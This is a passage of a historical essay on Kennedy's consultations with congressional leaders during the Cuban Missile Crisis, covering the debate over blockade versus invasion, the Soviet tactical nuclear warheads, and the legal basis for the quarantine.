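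McNamara answered that the invasion would have to begin with some 2,000 sorties against sites where about 8,000 Soviet personnel were stationed. Kennedy said the Soviet Union would see that as a far more direct attack than stopping a ship, and that it would be foolish to expect otherwise. He agreed that the blockade would offend the Soviets, but said an invasion would be "infinitely more offensive" and would lead them to seize Berlin at once.

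Fulbright assumed that Moscow would regard the destruction of the sites as Cuba's loss, while Kennedy assumed that Khrushchev would respond to the killing of thousands of Soviet soldiers as he would to an attack on his own country. Kennedy's assumption was much more plausible. Without a treaty, the Soviet Union had no formal duty to defend Cuba, but a government does not need a treaty to retaliate for the deaths of its own troops. Khrushchev had also put those troops and missiles there without one.

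Thompson had made the same point to the advisers on 18 October and could have argued it with some authority, but McCone does not record him answering Fulbright.

Fulbright had a stronger argument about the danger at sea. Kennedy could not rule out a clash with a Soviet ship, and he told the leaders that he expected Khrushchev to say that stopping even one meant war. But the Navy could decide how to treat each ship as it arrived. For example, the CIA's document collection *Crisis, 16-28 October 1962* records that on the morning of 25 October, an American destroyer hailed the tanker *Bucharest*, which replied that it was carrying petroleum to Havana. The destroyer let it continue under surveillance, and the ExComm decided later that morning not to board it. 2,000 bombing sorties could not have been as gradual. Kennedy had told Fulbright that if nuclear war was a possibility, any escalation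 should at least come with "some degree of control".

Kennedy said that every course was full of hazards, and he did not claim to know that his was right. He said the people best off were those whose advice he did not take, because it would never be tested. Russell interrupted to say that "the nettle is gonna sting anyway", and Kennedy agreed.

### What the other leaders wanted

Halleck noticed that McNamara now said an invasion would take seven days to prepare, after saying in a recent briefing that proper preparation would take three months. McCone's note does not give McNamara's explanation, though Kennedy had just said that the armed forces had already taken many preliminary steps.

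Halleck also asked whether the administration was absolutely sure that the weapons were offensive, and Kennedy said yes. McNamara then said that one might question whether the missiles were offensive, but that there was no doubt about the IL-28s, which were Soviet bombers. McCone called this "a most unusual statement" and wrote that nobody had raised such a doubt before. The remark was badly timed, since Kennedy was about to tell the country that he was stopping offensive weapons. McNamara may have meant only that a missile can be used to deter an attack as well as to launch one.

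Vinson asked whether the Joint Chiefs had approved the plans for an invasion. McNamara said that they had, and that they had worked on the plans for ten months and submitted them to the president several times. McCone noted in his memorandum that Vinson's question did not cover the blockade. McNamara's answer was accurate, but a listener could easily have concluded from it that the chiefs supported Kennedy's policy as a whole. Vinson advised that if the United States struck, it should use maximum force and finish quickly, because that would save American lives and bring the Cuban people over to the winning side.

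Hickenlooper preferred direct military action to the blockade. Like Fulbright, he thought that stopping ships would provoke the Soviets more, but his reason was their pride rather than the law. He said that turning their ships back on the open sea would humiliate them more than losing as many as 5,000 soldiers secretly stationed in Cuba. Kennedy might have answered that the Soviets could recall their ships without admitting why, but could not undo the soldiers' deaths.

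Saltonstall asked whether the blockade would be legal if the Organization of American States (OAS) did not support it. According to McCone, many of the senators expected the OAS to delay. Some also asked about the allies, and Kennedy read out a message from Harold Macmillan. Macmillan in effect promised British support at the United Nations but warned of dangers to Berlin, Turkey, Pakistan and Iran.

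Only Russell, Fulbright and Hickenlooper are recorded as wanting Kennedy to attack instead of starting with a blockade. Vinson explained how to attack if it became necessary, and Halleck and Saltonstall mostly asked questions. McCone attributes no remarks by name to Mansfield and Dirksen, the party leaders in the Senate, or to Humphrey, Kuchel, Smathers, Boggs or Taber. Some of them may have been among the unnamed senators who doubted the OAS.

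It is therefore an exaggeration to say that Congress wanted an invasion. Most of its more than 500 other members first heard about the missiles from Kennedy's speech or the news reports that followed, and the views of three senators are a poor guide to theirs. But no legislator argues for the blockade in McCone's memorandum or the published quotations from the tape. The men who said nothing may have agreed with Kennedy or with Russell, or seen little point in debating a decision that Kennedy was about to announce. Kennedy had reason to take the objections seriously, because Russell and Fulbright chaired the committees that would deal with any war and any settlement.

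### McCone's visits on 23 October

The ExComm took up the problem at its first meeting the next morning. The JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* include an item headed "Unity on the Home Front" on how to brief members of Congress and the press about the crisis and the reasons for Kennedy's decisions. Robert Kennedy said people were asking why the government had not reported the missiles earlier. The committee agreed to reply that the Soviets had built the sites very quickly.

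McCone's own record of that meeting, published by the State Department, says that the committee asked him to contact Fulbright, Russell, Vinson, Halleck, Dirksen and Hickenlooper, along with three newspaper columnists. He wrote up his talks with three of the six in the State Department's *Memorandum for the file, October 23*:

- **Russell** was less critical than he had been the night before. He still doubted that the blockade would work and worried about a confrontation with the Soviet Union. He accepted it only because he expected it to lead to the next stage, in which the United States would remove the missiles by its own means. McCone summed up his attitude as "reserved approval".
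- **Hickenlooper** approved of the speech, the blockade and the further action he expected. He trusted Kennedy but not some of his advisers, who he feared would talk the president into a weak compromise.
- **Vinson** approved of the speech and thought that military action would be necessary. He wanted 500,000 men for an invasion, twice McNamara's figure, with landings at ten or more places at once.

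The speech seems to have reassured them. McCone described Hickenlooper as "greatly relieved" by it. Russell at first thought that Kennedy had not clearly claimed the right to take military action. McCone went through a copy of the speech with him, and Russell then agreed that the president could act without further notice. On Monday evening Russell had treated the blockade as a substitute for an invasion, but he could now regard it as a first step towards one. Dillon and others who favoured an air strike had accepted the blockade in much the same way on 19 October.

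McCone may also have made the policy sound tougher than it was. He told Russell and Vinson he thought the United States had to remove Castro as well as the missiles, whereas Kennedy's speech had demanded only the removal of the missiles. Vinson said he wanted to get rid of Castro too. The softer criticism on 23 October is therefore weaker evidence of support for Kennedy's policy than it looks, because two of the three men had heard McCone's version of where it should lead, and McCone was reporting on his own success in winning them over.

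Vinson and Russell both wanted to know what the Joint Chiefs thought, and this time they got a fuller answer. McCone told them that the chiefs had wanted a sudden, unannounced strike, which would probably have given the best military result with the fewest American losses, but that civilians with wider responsibilities had to moderate that view. He said he had opposed such a strike himself. The president had already committed the country in public by the time the chairmen of both armed services committees learned that he had overruled his military advisers.

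According to McCone, none of the three thought the United States should have made a surprise attack. Russell thought a warning followed by a military operation might have been better than a blockade. This doesn't fit easily with his complaint on 22 October that giving notice would cost lives and that Kennedy had already warned the Soviets in September. But McCone noted at the time that Russell never specifically asked for a surprise attack. Russell may have become more cautious overnight, or he may have thought all along that the September warning was sufficient.

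McCone left no account of a talk with Fulbright, Dirksen or Halleck that day, so it is not clear that Fulbright had softened. McCone wrote that everyone he spoke to in Congress and the press had made him defend the government for not finding the missiles sooner and for not predicting them.

### The second meeting, on 24 October

Kennedy met the leaders again late on Wednesday afternoon. McCone's notes, in the CIA collection, again report that the whole leadership except Hayden attended. The Miller Center names nine legislators on the recording, all of whom had attended the first meeting. The quarantine had taken effect that morning, and the main question was what the Soviet ships heading for Cuba would do.

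McNamara told the leaders that the Navy had not intercepted any Soviet ships and had not needed to. McCone noticed that he "very carefully" avoided saying that any had turned back. McCone had seen reports that one ship, the *Kimovsk*, had turned back that morning when a Navy vessel confronted it. By six the next morning, the CIA had counted at least 14 of 22 Soviet ships turning back, and it believed that they had changed course around midday on 23 October, before Kennedy signed the quarantine order. If so, the reports of a confrontation with the *Kimovsk* were wrong, but the leaders had still not been told the best news of the crisis so far. McNamara may have been waiting for confirmation, because reports were still coming in.

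Mansfield also brought up a leak. The *New York Herald Tribune*, whose publisher had agreed on 21 October to hold back the news of the missiles, had printed an article by Rowland Evans that accurately detailed what everyone had said at the first meeting. The leaders agreed that they had to keep such discussions secret. The leak gives some support to Kennedy's earlier fear of telling Congress, but any of the officials present could also have talked to Evans. By then Kennedy's speech had made the missiles public, and the article revealed the leaders' opinions about a policy he had already announced.

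The mood had improved, mainly because of the OAS. Its members had endorsed the quarantine on 23 October, without the delay that some senators had predicted. No one voted against it, and the one delegate who abstained had no instructions. Russell, who had been so angry two days earlier, complimented Rusk on the result in front of Kennedy, and Dirksen, Hickenlooper and Mansfield strongly agreed.

Fulbright questioned McNamara at some length on whether the armed forces were doing everything needed to launch an invasion in the shortest possible time. McNamara described some of the preparations and repeated that he would need seven days. Fulbright evidently still thought an invasion was likely or desirable, but McCone does not record him attacking the blockade again. Smathers, whose state was closest to Cuba, asked about the missile sites. McCone told him the Soviets kept Cubans away from them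 except to build the camps.

The leaders had their best opportunity to offer advice on a decision that was still open when the discussion turned to diplomacy. Khrushchev had told the British philosopher Bertrand Russell that a top-level meeting might be useful. Rusk dismissed the exchange as unofficial, and Kennedy said several times that nobody had approached him about a summit. Dirksen said a meeting would be useless at that moment unless the two sides first agreed on guidelines that promised some constructive result. Kennedy agreed and said he would wait to see what happened when the ships reached the quarantine line in the next 24 hours.

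This was a minor consultation, although Dirksen was telling Kennedy something he already believed. Rusk also reported that U Thant, the acting Secretary-General of the United Nations, was about to call for a two-week moratorium. The administration had not settled on its reply, but McCone does not record Kennedy asking the leaders what it should be. At the end, the leaders agreed to stay on eight-hour alert in case Kennedy needed them again.

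## Whether earlier consultation would have changed the decision

If Kennedy had consulted a few of the congressional leaders over several days, he would probably still have chosen a blockade, although Russell would probably have kept arguing for an invasion. The leaders' calls for an invasion are the best evidence that Kennedy prevented a war by keeping Congress out of the decision. But many of his own advisers also wanted to attack when they first heard about the missiles, and they had most of a week to think again, while the leaders had about an hour.

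The answer depends largely on the kind of consultation. A single briefing for twenty legislators on 16 October would have produced first reactions and perhaps a leak. Two or three senior members who sat with the advisers all week would have heard the arguments that changed other people's minds.

### The argument that secrecy prevented a war

No congressional leader is recorded as defending the blockade on 22 October, and Russell and Fulbright both rejected it. Three days earlier the advisers had been almost evenly divided, and the blockade's supporters won a majority only that afternoon. If Russell had been in the room, the air strike would have had another forceful advocate, with more authority on military affairs than most of the civilians there. Kennedy might then have returned from Chicago to a recommendation to bomb.

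Legislators could also put public pressure on Kennedy. The Joint Chiefs had to obey when he overruled them in private, but a senator could call for a hearing or tell voters, two weeks before an election, that the president was refusing to act. Robert Kennedy, who was not at the 22 October meeting with congressional leaders, wrote in *Thirteen Days* that some of them were sceptical and agreed to keep quiet only because the moment was so dangerous. They had to stay silent for less than an hour before the speech. If the president had told them on 17 October, he would have needed their silence for five days, while he was still deciding.

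This argument matters largely because an invasion would have been dangerous. Soviet documents and testimony that came out decades later show that the danger was greater than anyone in Washington knew.

### The Soviet forces in Cuba

McNamara told congressional leaders that an invasion would begin with air attacks on about 8,000 Soviet personnel. The National Security Archive (2013), a George Washington University group that publishes declassified documents, puts the Soviet force at almost 43,000 troops. The Nuclear Museum counts 41,902, most of whom arrived in civilian clothes. McNamara may have meant only the men at the targets, but an invading army would have had to fight the whole force, which was about five times as large.

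The Soviet Union had also sent tactical nuclear weapons to use against a landing. These were meant for use on or near a battlefield and had a shorter range than the missiles that the U-2 had photographed. The table uses the National Security Archive's figures.

| Weapon | Nuclear warheads sent to Cuba | Type |
|---|---|---|
| FKR-1 cruise missile, fired from land | 80 | Tactical; range of about 111 miles |
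| Luna rocket | 12 | Tactical; short range |
| IL-28 bomber | 6 | Tactical; bombs |
| R-12 missile | 36 | Medium range; could reach the United States |
| R-14 missile | 24 | Longer range; the warheads never left their ship |

That makes 98 tactical warheads and 158 in all. The Nuclear Museum's total of 162 apparently adds four nuclear torpedoes, which Soviet submarines carried.

American intelligence did not detect any of these warheads during the crisis. Analysts spotted a Luna launcher in photographs taken on 25 October, but military planners discounted the possibility that it had nuclear warheads. They mistook the FKR cruise missiles for a non-nuclear coastal defence weapon. Some of those missiles were 15 miles from the American base at Guantánamo, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The last tactical warheads left Cuba by ship on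 1 December 1962, and the United States did not know what the ship was carrying. McNamara learned about the warheads from Soviet veterans at a conference in Havana in January 1992.

The time needed to prepare an invasion would have increased the danger. If Kennedy had taken Russell's advice on 22 October, the landing would have come at about 29 October, after McNamara's seven days of preparation. Soviet troops unloaded more of the tactical warheads on the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October. The commander of the missile division later reported that by 27 October he could have fired from all 24 of his R-12 launchers. Russell was right that the Soviets would use any delay to prepare, but an invasion could not have begun soon enough to stop them.

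It is less certain that Soviet officers would have used the tactical weapons. They needed codes from Moscow to fire the R-12s, but they could physically launch the tactical weapons themselves. In September the Soviet defence ministry drafted an order allowing commanders in Cuba to use them against an American attack if they lost contact with Moscow, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that commanders had received the same permission orally. On 22 October Malinovsky told the commander in Cuba to prepare to repel an invasion, but without the nuclear warheads. Five days later Moscow forbade him to use tactical nuclear weapons without its order.

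The National Security Archive concludes that Soviet forces would in all likelihood have used tactical nuclear weapons in their first salvo. The written orders don't support so strong a claim, since the last of them was a prohibition. But Moscow had evidently seen a need to issue it, and it would have been effective only if officers under heavy bombardment obeyed it.

If the defenders had used nuclear weapons against an American invasion of Cuba, the United States would probably have used them too. On 2 November Taylor told Kennedy that American forces would respond at once to such an attack with "overwhelming nuclear force" against military targets. Even without any nuclear explosions, the Pentagon expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days.

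An invasion would therefore have been a terrible risk, and Kennedy was right to resist it. But consulting Russell and Fulbright would not necessarily have led to one. Kennedy and his advisers did not know about the tactical warheads either, so the warheads cannot be why most of the advisers came to prefer a blockade. Kennedy could have discussed their actual reasons with a few senators on 17 or 18 October.

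### The advisers' first reaction

President Kennedy was upset when the meeting with the congressional leaders ended, but he was more philosophical when he talked it over later with his brother. According to Robert Kennedy, he said that the leaders were more militant than he was, but that their reaction was much the same as the advisers' had been on the first Tuesday.

Kennedy said something similar in public eight weeks later, in an interview with three television correspondents (American Presidency Project, *Television and Radio Interview*, 1962). He recalled that several members of Congress had suggested a different course, but thought that if they had spent the same five days looking at the alternatives, they "probably would have come out the same way that we did". He also said that his own side would probably have chosen less prudently if it had been forced to act in the first 24 hours.

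Kennedy's admission is persuasive because it did not flatter him. He could have used the success of the blockade to claim better judgement than his critics in Congress, but he gave much of the credit to having had more time. However, he had a reason to be generous, since he needed the same people's votes in the new year. He had also watched his advisers change their minds, but could only guess whether the congressional leaders would have done the same.

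Robert Kennedy agreed that time was valuable and thought secrecy was too. He wrote that if the advisers had worked in public, or had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a course with "far greater risks". This is a good argument for keeping the discussions out of the newspapers, but a much weaker one against confiding in Russell or Fulbright, because a private talk with the two senators would not have forced a quick decision unless one of them revealed the secret.

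Extra time did not make everyone cautious, however. Taylor and Bundy still wanted to begin with an air strike on 20 October. A week later, the Joint Chiefs again proposed air strikes and an invasion. That same day, after a missile shot down the U-2 over Cuba, the ExComm at first agreed almost unanimously, by Robert Kennedy's account, to bomb the anti-aircraft sites the next morning. The president held them back, saying he was less worried about the first step than about both sides escalating to the fourth and fifth.

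Most of these men had been studying the problem for eleven days. They had time to reconsider, but they also needed someone to keep asking what the Soviets would do next. On 22 October Kennedy put that question to the congressional leaders for only part of an hour before he had to leave for his speech. Over several days, he and Thompson could have pressed Fulbright much harder on his belief that Moscow would tolerate the deaths of thousands of its soldiers.

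### Fulbright in 1961 and 1962

Fulbright's case is the best test of whether early consultation could have produced more cautious advice, because Kennedy had consulted him about Cuba before. Fulbright gave the president a memorandum opposing the 1961 Bay of Pigs landing, and then spoke against it. He argued that the United States could tolerate Castro's government, which was "a thorn in the flesh" and not a mortal threat, and that an invasion was not justified.

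Other senators learned of Fulbright's opposition soon after the landing failed. At a hearing of the Foreign Relations Committee on 1 May 1961, Senator Wayne Morse asked Rusk whether anyone had opposed going ahead. The CIA's record of the session, *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Hearing on Cuba* (1961), mentions Fulbright's memorandum in connection with the answer. Kennedy said in his December 1962 interview that the executive branch's advice on the Bay of Pigs had been unanimous and wrong, so Fulbright had given him better advice than his own officials.

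The case refutes the idea that leaders of Congress always push a president towards war. It also shows that someone could argue with Kennedy in a secret meeting while a plan was still open. But Fulbright did not change Kennedy's mind, so the case does not prove that consultation works. He was also only one senator, with more sceptical views on Cuba than many of his colleagues. The case does not establish what he would have advised on 17 October 1962 either, because there were no Soviet nuclear missiles on the island in 1961.

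In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with James Fulbright, 1986* (1986), an interviewer asked Fulbright how he could oppose the Bay of Pigs landing and object to bullying small countries, yet want to attack the missiles. Fulbright answered that the missiles were a direct threat of a kind that had not existed in 1961. He also said he had depended entirely on the briefing because he had no background knowledge to check it against. Officials had shown him pictures of weapons that they said could soon be fired at the United States, and he felt he had to take their word for it.

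Fulbright also recalled that a government plane to Washington collected him in Fort Smith, Arkansas, and then picked up Russell and, he thought, Vinson in Atlanta. He said nobody had told them what the meeting was about, but they guessed that it concerned Cuba. They knew that troops and aircraft had been moving into Florida, and they took this to be preparation for a strike or a landing. They may therefore have arrived at the White House expecting Kennedy to announce an attack, in which case a limited blockade would have seemed a surprisingly small step.

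Fulbright added that he was close to Russell, regarded him as the Senate's best-informed member on military matters and had supported his position. So the two most important objections to the blockade, Russell's and Fulbright's, were not fully independent. Fulbright had his own argument about the danger of stopping Soviet ships, but he had also just spent a flight discussing Cuba with Russell, whom he trusted. If Kennedy had spoken to Fulbright alone earlier in the week, Fulbright might have relied less on Russell.

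Fulbright's memory of the meeting was unreliable in places. He said that Kennedy had mostly listened and had not argued much, but on the tape Kennedy disputed his points at some length. He also remembered discussing an air strike, perhaps with a landing, when he had asked for an all-out invasion. The interviewer suggested that his view had been an immediate gut reaction, and Fulbright agreed.

The tape gives some support to Fulbright's later explanation. When Kennedy asked him what he favoured, he said he wanted an invasion "on the basis of this information", in the History News Network's transcription, tying his advice to the briefing he had just heard. That makes it more likely that further information would have changed his mind, although he might still have preferred an invasion.

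### Three explanations of the leaders' views

A lack of time and information explains Fulbright's position fairly well. His case depended on an assumption about how the Soviets would see an attack on their own soldiers, and officials with long experience of Moscow had already rejected it. Several advisers who heard such arguments had moved away from an immediate attack within three or four days.

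It explains Russell less well. On 22 October he heard most of the main objections to an attack and disagreed with them. The next day he approved the policy with reservations but still favoured both an air strike and an invasion, according to the memorandum the State Department published.

Russell therefore seems to have had a settled view on Cuba. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's interview, Fulbright recalled Russell arguing that an air strike would also get rid of Castro, which a blockade was unlikely to do. If Fulbright remembered this correctly, Russell and Kennedy had partly different aims. More days of briefing could have persuaded Russell that a blockade might remove the missiles, but he might still have wanted an invasion to remove Castro.

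Officers who had studied the likely Soviet response professionally held a view close to Russell's, so his confidence was not simply ignorance. The Joint Strategic Survey Council, a group of senior officers who advised the Joint Chiefs, concluded on 17 October that the Soviet Union would not start a general war to defend Cuba. It expected only limited reactions, such as small military actions at sea or pressure on Berlin short of seizing it. Neither Russell nor the council knew about the tactical warheads.

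Bundy later told Lyndon Johnson, in a conversation that History in Pieces partly reproduces, that the prospect of an invasion had done more than any other single thing to settle the crisis, though he couldn't prove it. If so, Russell was right to want the invasion force ready, as Kennedy did. But threatening an invasion to persuade Khrushchev to withdraw was very different from invading, which would have sent American troops against tactical nuclear weapons.

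One night is also little time for anyone to change their mind. Several advisers had needed longer, and Russell might have moved further after a week with Thompson and McNamara, but there was no sign of this on 23 October.

Kennedy suggested a different explanation, that people speak more freely when they do not have to decide. In December 1962 he told the correspondents that there was a great difference between those who "advise or speak or legislate" and the man who must choose. He said it was easier to make speeches than to make the final judgement, and that advisers whose advice turned out badly could "move on to new advice". He included his own advisers in this, as well as Congress.

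Some of the evidence fits the idea that advisers were readier to urge force when they weren't responsible for the decision. Acheson held no office and argued hard for an air strike, and Robert Kennedy recalled that McCloy, another outside adviser, had at first wanted an attack and an invasion. But Taylor and the other chiefs called for an attack more consistently than almost anyone else, though they would have had to carry it out. Fulbright had no more responsibility for the decision in 1961 than in 1962, yet in 1961 he argued for restraint. Not being responsible may explain why Russell and Fulbright spoke to the president so bluntly, but it can't explain why they wanted an invasion.

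These explanations lead to different guesses about the effect of earlier consultation. Fulbright might well have come to support a blockade, given several days and a chance to question Thompson. Russell would more likely have taken Dillon's position, accepting a blockade if it came with a short deadline and a firm plan to attack afterwards. No one knows what Mansfield and Dirksen would have advised, and Kennedy could have learned a good deal by asking them.

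Earlier consultation would not have given the congressional leaders a veto, and Kennedy could still have disagreed with all of them. He had ignored Fulbright's advice in 1961 and the unanimous advice of the Joint Chiefs on 19 October 1962. The leaders could have made a blockade politically harder for him, but they could not have ordered an air strike.

Consulting Congress would have been riskiest on 16 and 17 October, the first two days, when an attack was the leading option among Kennedy's own advisers. Angry legislators could have strengthened the case for it before anyone had worked out an alternative. By the evening of 19 October the advisers had a detailed plan for a blockade and had spent the afternoon looking for its flaws. Kennedy could have shown that plan to Russell and Fulbright the next day, while he was still choosing between it and an air strike, and asked them to look for other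 flaws.

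## What legal authority the decision rested on

Kennedy ordered the quarantine on his own authority as president, since neither the ExComm nor the National Security Council had the power to order it. His lawyers offered four legal grounds: his command of the armed forces, the right of self-defence, the Rio Treaty and the Cuba Resolution, which Congress had passed that autumn. They disagreed about how many of these he needed. Scholars still argue about whether the Cuba Resolution authorised force. If it did, Kennedy acted with the permission of Congress even though he told its leaders so late.

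### A committee that could only advise

The NSC was an advisory body, so it could recommend a blockade but not order one. The Congressional Research Service notes that final decisions in the executive branch belong to the president, so the council had no power of command to delegate to a committee.

Kennedy set up the Executive Committee by his own order, NSAM 196. The order cited no statute and delegated no powers, and he could have abolished the committee the next day without asking anyone. Its title can mislead, because an executive committee in a company or a club often decides matters for a larger body.

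In *Interdiction of the Delivery of Offensive Weapons to Cuba*, the proclamation that put the quarantine into effect, Kennedy (1962) told the Secretary of Defense to enforce it and did not mention the ExComm or the NSC. McNamara sat on both, but he carried out the order as head of the Defense Department. The advisers' agreement may have made the policy wiser, but it could not have given Kennedy the legal power to stop foreign ships if he had lacked it.

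### What the lawyers advised

On 25 January 1961, five days after Kennedy took office and long before anyone found missiles in Cuba, Justice Department lawyers sent his brother, the new attorney general, an opinion he had requested on blockading the island. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority of the President to Blockade Cuba* (1961) concluded that a president could impose a blockade as part of a war, and that self-defence might conceivably justify one too. Cuba, other countries and their citizens could probably challenge the measure in American courts. Lawfare's *Blockading Cuba???* notes that the participants' own histories make the blockade sound like a spur-of-the-moment idea. The opinion proves only that somebody asked the question early, but it makes the quick legal answers of October 1962 less surprising.

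On 30 August 1962, the day after a U-2 photographed the anti-aircraft sites, the same lawyers considered Soviet missile bases specifically. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority Under International Law to Take Action* (1962) advised that the United States could use force to prevent or remove such bases. It would first have to turn to the collective security organisations it belonged to, if time permitted, and could use only the minimum force necessary.

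On 19 October Rusk wanted the advisers to hear the legal position before they discussed military action. According to the record on Teaching American History, he was about to call on Meeker, the State Department lawyer, when Robert Kennedy signalled and named his deputy, Nicholas Katzenbach. Katzenbach said that the president had "ample constitutional and statutory authority" for any military measures he needed, and that a declaration of war was unnecessary. He would have relied on self-defence under international law. Meeker agreed that a declaration was unnecessary and thought it would weaken the American position, but he wanted the OAS to approve the action.

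Acheson, a lawyer, sided with Katzenbach and said he could not accept any requirement of OAS approval. As the morning session broke up, Robert Kennedy said there was ample legal basis for a blockade. Meeker replied that there was, if the OAS passed a suitable resolution. "That's all political; it's not legal," Kennedy answered. On his way out, he half-jokingly told Katzenbach to remember whom he was working for.

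Bauer uses the missile crisis as one of two historical cases in an article on how government lawyers respond to pressure in emergencies. The attorney general's joke is a small example of such pressure. Meeker did not give way, and three days later the attorney general had come to agree with him.

The fullest statement of the legal case is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Legal and Practical Consequences of a Blockade of Cuba* (1962), an unsigned memorandum of the same day. The Justice Department's editors suggest that Meeker may have written it, perhaps with Katzenbach's help. The memorandum argues that the old rule that a blockade requires a state of war is circular. Lawyers had defined blockade as a wartime right, so a country that claimed the right was in effect claiming to be at war. The memorandum therefore recommends claiming all the rights of a blockading nation without declaring war.

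In 1902, when Britain blockaded Venezuela over unpaid debts, the United States told it either to declare war or to end the blockade. The memorandum admitted that Cuba and the Soviet bloc could also regard an American blockade as an act of war. According to the JFK Library's minutes, Rusk told the council on 22 October that, if asked, the government should say the blockade was not an act of war.

### The commander in chief

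The October memorandum was most confident about Kennedy's power as commander in chief. It concluded that he could order a blockade without any vote in Congress, and it doubted that Congress could limit this right. The Office of Legal Counsel published three precedents with it:

- In 1861 Abraham Lincoln blockaded the Southern ports while Congress was away. The Supreme Court later upheld the blockade in the *Prize Cases*.
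- In 1898 William McKinley blockaded Cuba, then a Spanish colony, three days before Congress declared war on Spain.
- In 1950 Harry Truman blockaded Korea after the United Nations Security Council had asked for help, and did not seek authority from Congress.

None of the three precedents closely resembles 1962. Fighting had already begun in 1861 and 1950, and in 1898 Congress had just directed the president to use the army and navy to make Spain give up Cuba. In October 1962 nobody had fired on the United States, and Congress had given no such direction. The precedents do show that presidents had ordered blockades before a declaration of war, which was the narrower point that the memorandum's argument required.

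Lincoln was less sure of his powers than the lawyers of 1962 were of Kennedy's. Fisher (2019), in *Congress Must Protect Its Constitutional Power over War*, recalls that Lincoln told Congress he had acted "whether strictly legal or not" and trusted it to ratify what he had done. Congress did so, but Kennedy did not ask Congress to ratify the quarantine.

In Fisher's view, any military action except a response to a sudden attack needs approval from Congress, through a declaration of war or an ordinary statute. One of Fisher's examples is close to a quarantine. During an undeclared naval war with France in the late 1790s, Congress authorised the president to seize ships sailing to French ports, but John Adams ordered the navy to seize ships sailing from them as well. In 1804 the Supreme Court held unanimously that Adams had gone beyond the statute.

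The October memorandum expresses doubt that Congress could limit a president's use of the navy, but it does not mention that ruling, which is evidence against this view. The ruling would not have made the quarantine unlawful, because no statute in 1962 barred Kennedy from stopping particular ships. But it weakens the argument that, because a president commands the forces, his naval orders are lawful whatever Congress has said.

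Under Fisher's view of the Constitution, Kennedy needed Congress's approval because the missiles were a threat and not yet an attack, but under the lawyers' view he did not. Presidents have continued to act on something like the lawyers' view, and the Senate has often let them. In April 2026, the Senate rejected a measure that would have made Donald Trump end an energy blockade of Cuba unless Congress approved the blockade, according to Newsday (2026).

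### Self-defence and the Rio Treaty

International law might have barred Kennedy from stopping Soviet ships even if the Constitution allowed it. The United Nations Charter generally prohibits force, with exceptions including self-defence against an armed attack. Katzenbach and Acheson thought self-defence was enough justification. Meeker told the advisers that the situation in Cuba was not an armed attack on any country. The October memorandum called self-defence a difficult argument for the same reason, though it noted that some writers would not require a country to wait until it was helpless before defending itself.

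Rusk had a more practical objection. On 22 October he told the council that appealing to Article 51, the Charter's provision on self-defence, might give the Soviet Union a basis for attacking Turkey. If a nearby missile base counted as an attack, the Soviets could make the same claim about the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey.

The Rio Treaty offered a way round this. The Charter lets regional organisations deal with threats to peace in their own area. Under Articles 6 and 8 of the treaty, the American states could meet as an "Organ of Consultation" and recommend measures, including armed force, by a two-thirds vote, which meant fourteen votes. Meeker admitted that the argument had one weakness, because Article 53 of the Charter requires the Security Council to authorise any "enforcement action" by a regional body, and the Soviet Union had a veto there. He thought the United States could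 argue reasonably well that a quarantine was not enforcement action. He was unsure of winning a majority on the point, but the United States could at least block a vote against it.

Asking the Organization of American States (OAS) first would have given away the secret. Edwin Martin, who handled Latin America at the State Department, expected 14 votes at once and perhaps 17 to 19 within a day if the administration approached the heads of state at the last minute. Robert Kennedy worried that Martin might be wrong, and that the president would be in an impossible position if he asked the OAS and lost or had to wait.

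The October memorandum suggested acting first and seeking approval immediately afterwards. The United States would claim to be acting in an emergency on behalf of the regional organisation, which could then ratify or reject the blockade. This approach was easier to defend for a blockade than for an attack, because the United States could lift a blockade if the vote failed but could not undo an attack. The legal advice therefore favoured the policy Kennedy chose. There is little sign that it was his main reason, since in the recorded meetings he talked far more about Berlin and the missiles a strike would miss.

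By the afternoon of 22 October the attorney general had changed his position. He told the council that the blockade would be illegal without OAS support and that the fourteen votes were of the greatest importance. Rusk now took the looser view, saying that modern weapons had created a new situation to which the old rules should not apply literally.

When Senator Saltonstall asked President Kennedy that evening whether the blockade would be legal without the OAS, Kennedy answered that it probably would not, but that the United States would go ahead anyway. The State Department publishes this exchange in McCone's paraphrase, so the exact words are uncertain. The answer suggests that Kennedy saw OAS approval as valuable support, not as a condition for acting.

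Kennedy never had to act on it, because the OAS approved the measures on 23 October by 19 votes to none. He signed the proclamation at 7:06 that evening. He had announced the quarantine before the vote but began enforcing it only afterwards, a better arrangement than the one treated as defensible in the memorandum. The result also had diplomatic value, since Thompson had told the advisers that legality mattered to the Soviets.

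The OAS vote gave the United States a legal basis to cite to other governments that might question its right to stop ships, but it could not replace a vote in Congress if the Constitution required one. The October memorandum treated international and constitutional law separately, while later arguments about the crisis often conflate them.

### What Kennedy told the public

In his television speech, Kennedy said he was acting to defend American security and under authority "entrusted to me by the Constitution as endorsed by the resolution of the Congress". On a natural reading, the Constitution gave him the power and Congress had only endorsed its use.

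Kennedy gave the Cuba Resolution slightly more weight in the proclamation. He claimed authority under "the Constitution and statutes of the United States" and said he was acting in accordance with the resolutions of Congress and the OAS. He presumably counted the Cuba Resolution among the statutes, since it is the only act of Congress that the proclamation mentions. He did not cite Article 51.

The proclamation ordered the navy to "interdict" surface-to-surface missiles, bombers, bombs, certain rockets, warheads and their equipment. Its orders to the navy used neither "blockade" nor "quarantine". McNamara could add other kinds of military material to the list without a new proclamation. The navy could order ships to identify themselves, stop, submit to a search or change course. It could use force only in self-defence or if a ship disobeyed after reasonable efforts to communicate with it,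 and then only as much as necessary. These limits matched the advice of 30 August to use the least force that would work.

### How Congress wrote the Cuba Resolution

Congress had been pressing Kennedy about Cuba since August, when Senator Keating and other Republicans began a public campaign for a stronger policy. According to Naftali and Zelikow, the campaign grew on 7 September, when Republican leaders began calling for much tougher action against the island as soon as Mansfield introduced the request to call up reservists. Hulme (2021), in *Congress, the Cuba Resolution and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, counts more than 2,000 mentions of Cuba in floor speeches in the few weeks before the crisis. Members mentioned a blockade 72 times in those speeches, all before Kennedy knew about the missiles.

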